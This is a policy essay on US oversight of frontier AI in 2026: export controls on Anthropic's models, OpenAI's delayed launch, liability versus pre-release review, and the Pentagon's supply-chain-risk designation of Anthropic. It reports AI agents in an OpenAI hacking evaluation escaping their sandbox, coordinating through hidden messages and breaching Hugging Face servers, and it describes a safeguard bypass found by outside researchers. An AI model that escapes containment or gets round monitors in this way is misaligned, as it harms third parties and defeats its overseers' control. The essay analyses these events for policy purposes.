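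Londoño goes furthest towards accepting a compulsory regime. He asks Congress for a process bound by statute, limited to "significant risks" and with constitutional checks on the regulators. His autumn articles add conditions. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) writes that a federal law must override the states' AI laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) argues that the government's own power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, so he considers limits on officials as urgent as limits on companies.

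This strategy risks Congress writing a different law from the one Cato wants. Londoño (2026) acknowledges in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the incoming Congress have shown an appetite for heavy-handed regulation. He counts on the threat of a presidential veto to keep the law light, which means relying on the restraint of the same White House whose unrestrained powers he complained about in July.

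### The case for mandatory vetting

Supporters of compulsory review start from many of the same facts. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, treats the Fable episode as "relationship-based" policy that looks political even if it isn't. He writes that a rival model with similar capabilities met a vastly different response. He wants every developer of frontier models to submit them for independent evaluation, and any model that fails to be kept off the market. He also says that any block should expire after a set time and be reversible where possible, and that evaluators should publish as much of their reasoning as they can.

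Sexton says the government already has a standing veto over model releases, so the aim is not to give it one. His rule would keep failed models off the market, which is hard to describe as anything but a veto, though it would at least set a procedure. He concedes the libertarians' main points, that agencies can take years over decisions developers make in months and that this administration or a later one could use the power for reasons other than safety. His main alternative to a government examiner is a licensed private auditor. He also thinks CAISI cannot assess models systematically on its $15 million budget, and he wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year.

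Lyons argued that nobody can certify an AI model. In Lyons's view, a drug's properties are fixed and its risks measurable, while a language model meets a nearly infinite range of inputs and fails in ways that its own makers cannot predict, so a certificate would give "a false sense of security". Olaizola Rosenblat, who wants the June order's review made mandatory, grants that the comparison with drugs is imperfect and that tests for many harms are immature. But she makes an exception for hacking, because a model either exploits an existing flaw or does not.

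That answer works for measuring what a model can do, but less well for deciding whether the model is safe to sell, which also depends on how well its safeguards resist people who try to get round them. Testers can't try every trick, so a finding that safeguards held for 30 days is weaker than a finding that a model can break into a server.

In *Our Priorities*, the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, asks for less than Sexton does. It calls for baseline standards for evaluating advanced models before and after deployment, arguing that no consistent requirements exist now. Such standards need not include a veto before launch. But the Alliance also backs the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, according to coverage that Rep. Lieu's office republished. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objects that the bill would give the government sweeping power to shut down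 AI systems, and Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, predicts that it would seriously harm competition and security.

### Mythos and the Hugging Face breach

Libertarians and safety advocates draw opposite lessons from the Mythos episode. Lyons says it shows that companies police themselves, because Anthropic found the danger in its own tests and held the model back without a government mandate. A few days earlier, in a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, Hardin (2026) had argued that only Anthropic's choice prevented havoc, and that the company could have chosen otherwise. Both describe the event correctly. Anthropic's caution is good evidence of how Anthropic behaves, but it is poor evidence of how the next company to reach the same capability will behave under more commercial pressure.

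The next serious case, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", went less well. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the models, working as agents, got out. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks left messages for each other in a shared software store, found a route to the internet, and looked for solutions elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, ran code on dozens of its servers, and took some private data.

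On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that agents were using an improvised message board to move through its network. Staff on call decided that the evaluation need not stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July. A leading company with strong reasons to avoid such an embarrassment missed its own warnings, which weakens the case for relying on self-policing.

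The breach is much weaker evidence for a check before release. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to sell, so it would never have reached such a check. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made this objection in May. She said in Politico's *Why AI vetting is freaking people out* that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, and that barriers to release would lengthen the time that outside experts have no access to the models.

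Lawmakers nonetheless responded to the breach by pressing for incident reports and mandatory tests before deployment, according to another article on Rep. Lieu's website. Sexton's plan addresses the problem more directly because it includes oversight throughout development. But officials who can inspect and interrupt unfinished research have more leverage over a company than officials who can only delay a launch.

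### Can liability replace review?

Most libertarians would have the government punish harm after it happens instead of requiring developers to get permission beforehand. Thierer told Politico that this approach is "the heart and soul" of how America governs computing. In the system Lyons describes, courts make developers pay for the injuries their models cause, each case reveals which design choices are dangerous, and the industry gradually builds standards from the results. Relying on lawsuits also means that no official can hold up a launch. For common harms of moderate size, such as bad advice or a faulty product, this is a respectable alternative, and it compensates victims, which a review does not.

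Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because the company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $1 billion, so a developer that considered only its own losses would pay no more than $1 billion to remove the danger. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap, but an insurer needs some idea of the odds, and Lyons's own argument against certification is that nobody can estimate them.

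His process of learning from lawsuits has a related weakness, since it depends on many injuries small enough to survive. The lesson from a first catastrophe comes too late for its victims. Damages can replace stolen funds, but they can't recall a dangerous program that attackers have already copied. The damage may also be hard to trace. The Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* proposes holding hackers and fraudsters accountable under existing law, but that does little about a ransomware gang in a country that won't extradite it.

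These limits justify some precaution before release for a narrow class of severe dangers, the same class for which Londoño would accept rules set by Congress, but they do not by themselves justify a veto. Toner suggested bringing agencies in early as advisers, so that the cybersecurity agency CISA could have used Mythos to prepare the operators of power grids and hospitals. That would give defenders time without giving officials control over a company's revenue, though it would still depend on the developer agreeing to share the model.

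## How a voluntary review gained force: Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

The new review's voluntary nature was first tested a week after Trump signed the June order, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public but limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

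Agencies had not yet built the order's benchmark, so neither model was formally "covered". Anthropic had still let US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations test Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the testers together spent thousands of hours and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. Much of the protection comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still reach only harmless material. The company expected people to find small gaps, because no developer knows how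 to make a model immune to jailbreaks.

### The letter of 12 June

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the news reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

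The two sides give different accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, contrasts this with Anthropic's view that a tester had found a narrow gap that exposed a few minor flaws. Anthropic's statement does not mention a request to withdraw. But an official told Axios that the administration had first "tried to get Anthropic to pause", according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, and Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted such requests. Officials most likely did make such a request, and Anthropic refused it.

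At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence from his department. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. A foreign national, for this purpose, is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The ban therefore covered visiting students in Boston, customers in Toronto and some of Anthropic's own staff.

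Lutnick did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Reddie remarks that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably by making the order's burden visible at home. Still, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and faced prosecution if it did not, so it had good reason to choose the safest course.

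Lutnick imposed the controls in a letter to one company, using a 2018 statute. Some commentary wrongly says they came by executive order, but the June order gave him no new power to impose them. Executive orders appear in the Federal Register, whereas the public learned of Lutnick's letter from Anthropic and could read it only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

### Protest, partial easing and return

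On Sunday 14 June a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported just over 40 signatures that evening, and its *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 two days later. The signatories called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. They also said Amazon's technique had unlocked only secure code review, which several rival models could do just as well.

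The signatories also complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The two complaints are in slight tension. If rivals are about as good, defenders can switch to them and lose little, and if Fable is clearly the best, attackers want it too. The signatories can answer that a model may be the best at repairing code without being unusually good at attack, but that claim about Fable needs its own evidence.

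AI Village, a group that runs public attacks on AI models at the hacker convention DEF CON, helped draft the letter. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that states may regulate their AI companies, but objects that a determined attacker can get round any language model's safeguards, so a government could not consistently enforce a demand for perfect resistance. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, also doubts that any technical fix lasts. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that uncontrolled access to such models is dangerous, but that strict controls drive foreign buyers to develop alternatives, as they did with night-vision equipment and communications satellites.

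On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked what technical evidence he had, whether his department had tested every developer's models against the same standard, and what would get the controls lifted. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

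Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June with a second letter, which gave approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed under the ban. The list of approved organisations included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick wrote that he could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

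He withdrew the rest of the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the danger that the models would end up in the wrong hands, or "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

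Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the evaluators, and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government research. Some of this continues work the company was already doing. The government committed to much less. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls has no criteria for reimposing them and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

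### OpenAI's staggered launch

OpenAI went through a quieter version of this. It had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. On 24 June he spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the science adviser's, asked OpenAI to release the model at first only to partners the government had approved. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

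The limited preview began with around 20 companies on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It adds that such a process should not "become the long-term default", and that OpenAI was going along with it because this looked like the quickest way to a broad release.

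CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began. According to Fortune (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and said OpenAI had made many changes along the way.

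When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decided the timing.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a company exports when it sends an item abroad, and also when it releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second case a deemed export. If a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to a visiting engineer from Brazil, the law treats the design as exported to Brazil. Lutnick relied on the same idea to reach foreigners already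 in the country.

His letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors to China, often ahead of public rules. The letters take effect at once, without public comment. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that they also need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

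Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of China, Russia, Venezuela, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia or some other countries on separate lists. Section 4817(b)(1) of the statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

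Neither provision fits well. The military-intelligence rule permits a private letter, but it concerns a short list of countries, and Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons. Section 4817 has no such list, but in their questions to Lutnick, the House members treated an interagency process and public notice as requirements of that section, and Kessler testified that no interagency review took place.

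A more basic doubt is whether using a hosted model involves an export at all. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users receive its answers but not its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model and that someone would need to run a copy. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or exchanges these in speech or writing. A Fable user sees no source code and no weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has also said merely potential access is not a release.

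BIS's past advice is another obstacle. Mayer Brown's lawyers list three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the industry has relied on for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to settle doubt about what the law already covers.

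Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's skill through distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to the model and training another model on the answers. Access would then amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not turn access through a chat window into a release. The analogy is good but not decisive, because the regulation explicitly excludes object code and does not mention hosted models.

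Rozenshtein suggests the other reply. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable told a user how to build a controlled attack tool, that answer might count as technology, and the user would have received it. On this theory, Commerce could act against dangerous answers without claiming that all use is an export. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build. A ban on all use would need proof that Anthropic's filters fail badly enough to let such answers through, which was in dispute.

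The law most clearly covers Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly. They may include the researchers who would have to repair the safeguards, and Lutnick exempted the company's foreign staff for Mythos 5 within two weeks.

Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, called the legal framework "facially plausible" and thought it better than the one behind the Pentagon's earlier supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, is more sceptical. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, removing the order the company had asked a court to strike down. Mayer Brown describes a tidier option that BIS still has, which is to publish a control stating the technical threshold at which a model needs a licence.

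### Why critics call it licensing

For 18 days in June, Anthropic needed an actual licence to serve foreign users. The Center for American Progress makes a broader charge, that releasing a frontier model to anybody now requires a de facto licence. Its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the export controls an "implicit threat" for all future frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, had come to much the same view by 26 June. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the arrangement as "de facto involuntary licensing" and says that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a company must do to pass.

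Officials' own statements have strengthened the critics' case. When Lutnick announced Fable's return, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported. At the July hearing, Kessler was asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. He answered that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers who stay outside the June order's process are now aware of it. His answer is the best single piece of evidence for de facto licensing, because he heads the agency responsible for export controls and tied the use of its legal powers to refusing the voluntary programme. The White House official who denied that any permission was necessary was right about the text of the order, but a company's lawyers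 would also have to consider Kessler's answer.

There is less evidence that fear moved OpenAI. The Center for American Progress considers it certain, probably rightly, that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. But OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, according to Axios' source, and had half expected to stagger the launch. It was surprised that customers had to be approved individually. Some delay might well have happened without the June letter, though perhaps not on those terms.

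Both cases also involve models with exceptional hacking skills, and the source who explained the GPT-5.6 request referred to "models of that caliber". The cases therefore support a claim only about a small group of the most capable models. Developers of less capable models can learn little from them, except that the threshold for that group is unclear.

Nearly all of these critics think the government should have some power over AI models. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, wants the government to be able to block a model in extraordinary situations. But MacKenzie, in *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic’s Latest AI Model*, quotes him as saying that this decision "fails that test" of consistent,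 rules-based treatment. Even Anthropic says the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and open process. Free-market critics are less willing to accept this power. The R Street Institute points out that all software has flaws and asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use whenever someone reports one.

### The charge of political punishment

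Suspicion of a political motive arises partly because Anthropic was already in court against the administration over the Pentagon's designation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also responded to the export controls with a post celebrating his decision to have "kicked" the company out of his building, though the post doesn't show that he had any part in Lutnick's decision. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, stresses that the government had reviewed the model before launch and then shut it down within a day of a corporate complaint.

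The government's different treatment of other models is harder to explain. Anthropic repeated the Amazon work on its rivals' models and on its own older ones. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but the security experts behind the open letter said much the same. The government left those models on sale and reportedly had no plans to control others with similar capabilities. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) objects to this unequal treatment, as EFF does, and argues that Lutnick should have been writing to other laboratories too.

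Officials may have worried less about the flaws that Amazon's researchers found than about the model behind the safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A way around its safeguards could therefore matter more than the same bypass on GPT-5.5, even if the first person to use it found nothing special. Whether a limited bypass makes a broader one more likely is a technical question, and by 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The concern was reasonable enough to investigate, but it less clearly justified a worldwide ban on 90 minutes' notice.

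The complaint came from Amazon, which also counts somewhat against a political plot. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. The order in which Lutnick lifted the controls also fits a security motive. He first restored Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards but a short list of vetted users, and then Fable 5, once Anthropic had closed the gap. An official who only wanted to hurt the company would have had little reason to proceed in that order.

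The quick reversal is weak evidence against a political motive, because a punishment can be brief and Anthropic made concessions to secure the reversal. The company was preparing to go public, and Bove notes that open hostility from the government could have hindered that. However, none of Anthropic's published commitments concerns its Pentagon contract terms or the political content of its models, where a politically motivated official would be expected to seek changes.

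The delay to GPT-5.6 is the strongest evidence that officials weren't pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. OpenAI was not in open conflict with the administration, its model had comparable skills, and officials held it back too. But they treated OpenAI much more gently. OpenAI got a request before its launch and kept about 20 customers, while Anthropic got a legal order three days after its launch, under threat of prosecution, and lost them all. By the time they delayed GPT-5.6, officials had also been accused for two weeks of singling out Anthropic, so the delay can't fully show what they had intended earlier.

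This may be mostly because OpenAI agreed when officials asked it to hold back and Anthropic, by Sacks's account, did not. If so, Lutnick penalised Anthropic for refusing to cooperate, and its quarrel with the Pentagon may have played no part. That would clear him of political revenge, but it would also mean that the company suffered for declining a request it was legally free to decline.

The government's own files could settle much of the question. Kessler told the House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models through CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. An assessment of Fable 5 dated before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, along with results from the same tests on GPT-5.5, would show whether Lutnick had a technical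 reason to treat the two models differently.

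## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence of political retaliation

Critics who expect officials to misuse model reviews usually cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which began months before the review programme existed. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift two limits on military use of its Claude models. A federal judge in California found that this unconstitutionally punished the company for its speech, but a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation.

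### From a contract negotiation to a sanction

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

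That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do with data about Americans.

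The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a say in military operations, which is a reasonable position for a buyer. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander could hardly depend on such a call during an operation.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience"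 agree.

The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was ordering the designation and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Formal letters dated 3 March followed. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the Pentagon had never applied such a designation to an American company.

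### What the designation does

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts and stop other contractors from using its products in that work. Hegseth issued two designations under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The 2011 defence authorisation act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
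| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The harm | Sabotaging, maliciously adding a function to, or otherwise "subverting" a national security system | Sabotaging, extracting data from, or otherwise "manipulating" information technology |
| What the official must find | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Supplier's chance to respond | No standard advance hearing; the official must explain the decision to congressional committees | Notice and a chance to respond, which the official may postpone in an urgent case |
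| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in Northern California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court the statute allows |

The Pentagon had an easier case under the 2018 law, because an American supplier is more easily described as "any person" than as "an adversary".

Neither statute covers Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. Taken literally, his announcement would have forced a company that sews army uniforms to stop using Claude to write its advertisements. Government lawyers later conceded in the California case that he had no statutory basis for the ban. By then more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic about the risks of dealing with it. Anthropic estimated that the sanctions, if they took full effect, would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026.

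### The test for retaliation

The government may choose its suppliers, but the First Amendment generally forbids it to punish a company for protected speech. As the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) summarizes the Supreme Court's test, a plaintiff must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that officials responded with an act harmful enough to deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again, and that the speech caused the act. The government can still win if it shows that it would have done the same thing without any wish to retaliate, but showing that it could lawfully have done so is not enough.

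The government did not dispute that its measures were harmful enough to count as retaliation, but it argued that Anthropic had not been punished for speech because the quarrel was about contract terms. Lin rejected this argument. A company keeps its right to publish its views while it negotiates a contract, and Amodei had published a long essay on the dangers of military AI in January and given a newspaper interview in February. His statement of 26 February also concerned how far any government should use such technology.

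Causation is much harder to prove. The timing favours Anthropic, because the sanctions came a day after Amodei's statement. The officials' language does too. Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and attacked its ideology. In the four-page memo that justified the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo is strong evidence of retaliation because it lists press statements among the reasons for the sanction.

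But the same memo also blames Anthropic's contract terms and its supposed demand for an approval role in operations. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the government's case more strongly. In a private meeting two days before Amodei's statement, he demanded that Anthropic accept the clause. As far as the record shows, he did not ask Amodei to stop talking. A company that refused the clause in silence would have missed the same deadline. Lin points out that the press had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, but this only partly answers the objection.

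Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the federal housing-finance regulator also had to stop using it or why a contractor could not use it for unrelated work.

### Lin's rulings in California

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended all the measures before her while the case went on. AEI reports that she concluded the measures were probably unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. She also doubted that § 3252 covered Anthropic's conduct. In a passage reproduced in Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment*, she wrote that the statute is directed at "covert acts or hacks", while Anthropic had stated its position openly in negotiations. The Pentagon could still lawfully replace Claude with another product.

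Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August without a trial because she found no material dispute about the facts. By then she had the government's internal record, which offered little support for the designation. Michael had written his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it himself while he was negotiating the contract. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which makes it hard to believe that he thought Anthropic was a saboteur.

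The government's technical case had also weakened. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, that installed models do not change by themselves, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. The government did not rebut this evidence. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could do the same, and that only Anthropic's questions and public criticism distinguished it from them.

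The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm. She added that a supplier that wanted to corrupt its model could do so under any contract, so the refusal could not explain the designation. Her second argument is clever, but it conflicts with Hegseth's ultimatum, which offered to spare the company if it signed. The government cannot easily explain the conflict either, because if signing would have removed the threat, the Pentagon was not very worried about sabotage.

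Lin also found that the designation was arbitrary and violated the statute's procedures, and that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond first. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government had to undo the sanctions but did not have to keep buying Claude.

*Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) criticises officials for making flimsy security allegations and attacking companies on social media. The attacks were also a tactical mistake, because Lin used them as evidence of motive.

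A week after the ruling, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right in one sense, because the § 4713 designation was still in force and Lin had no power to review it.

### The appeals court's decision

The D.C. Circuit had refused on 8 April to suspend that designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They decided who would suffer more from an interim order and did not settle whether the designation was lawful. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reviewed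 its own decision in June and upheld it.

At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the Pentagon had to try less intrusive measures first and could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

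Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had more than once refused a request from a government user. The parties had also recently disagreed about whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. On due process, he held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision. On speech, he held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supports more regulation of AI.

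The two courts disagree less about the technology than it seems. Anthropic cannot switch off a model inside the Pentagon, as Lin found, but before delivery it can train a model to refuse some tasks, as Katsas emphasised. A refusal at the wrong moment could endanger soldiers even if no one meant harm. However, Lin's order shows that the incidents prove little. One refusal occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the sanctions, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation.

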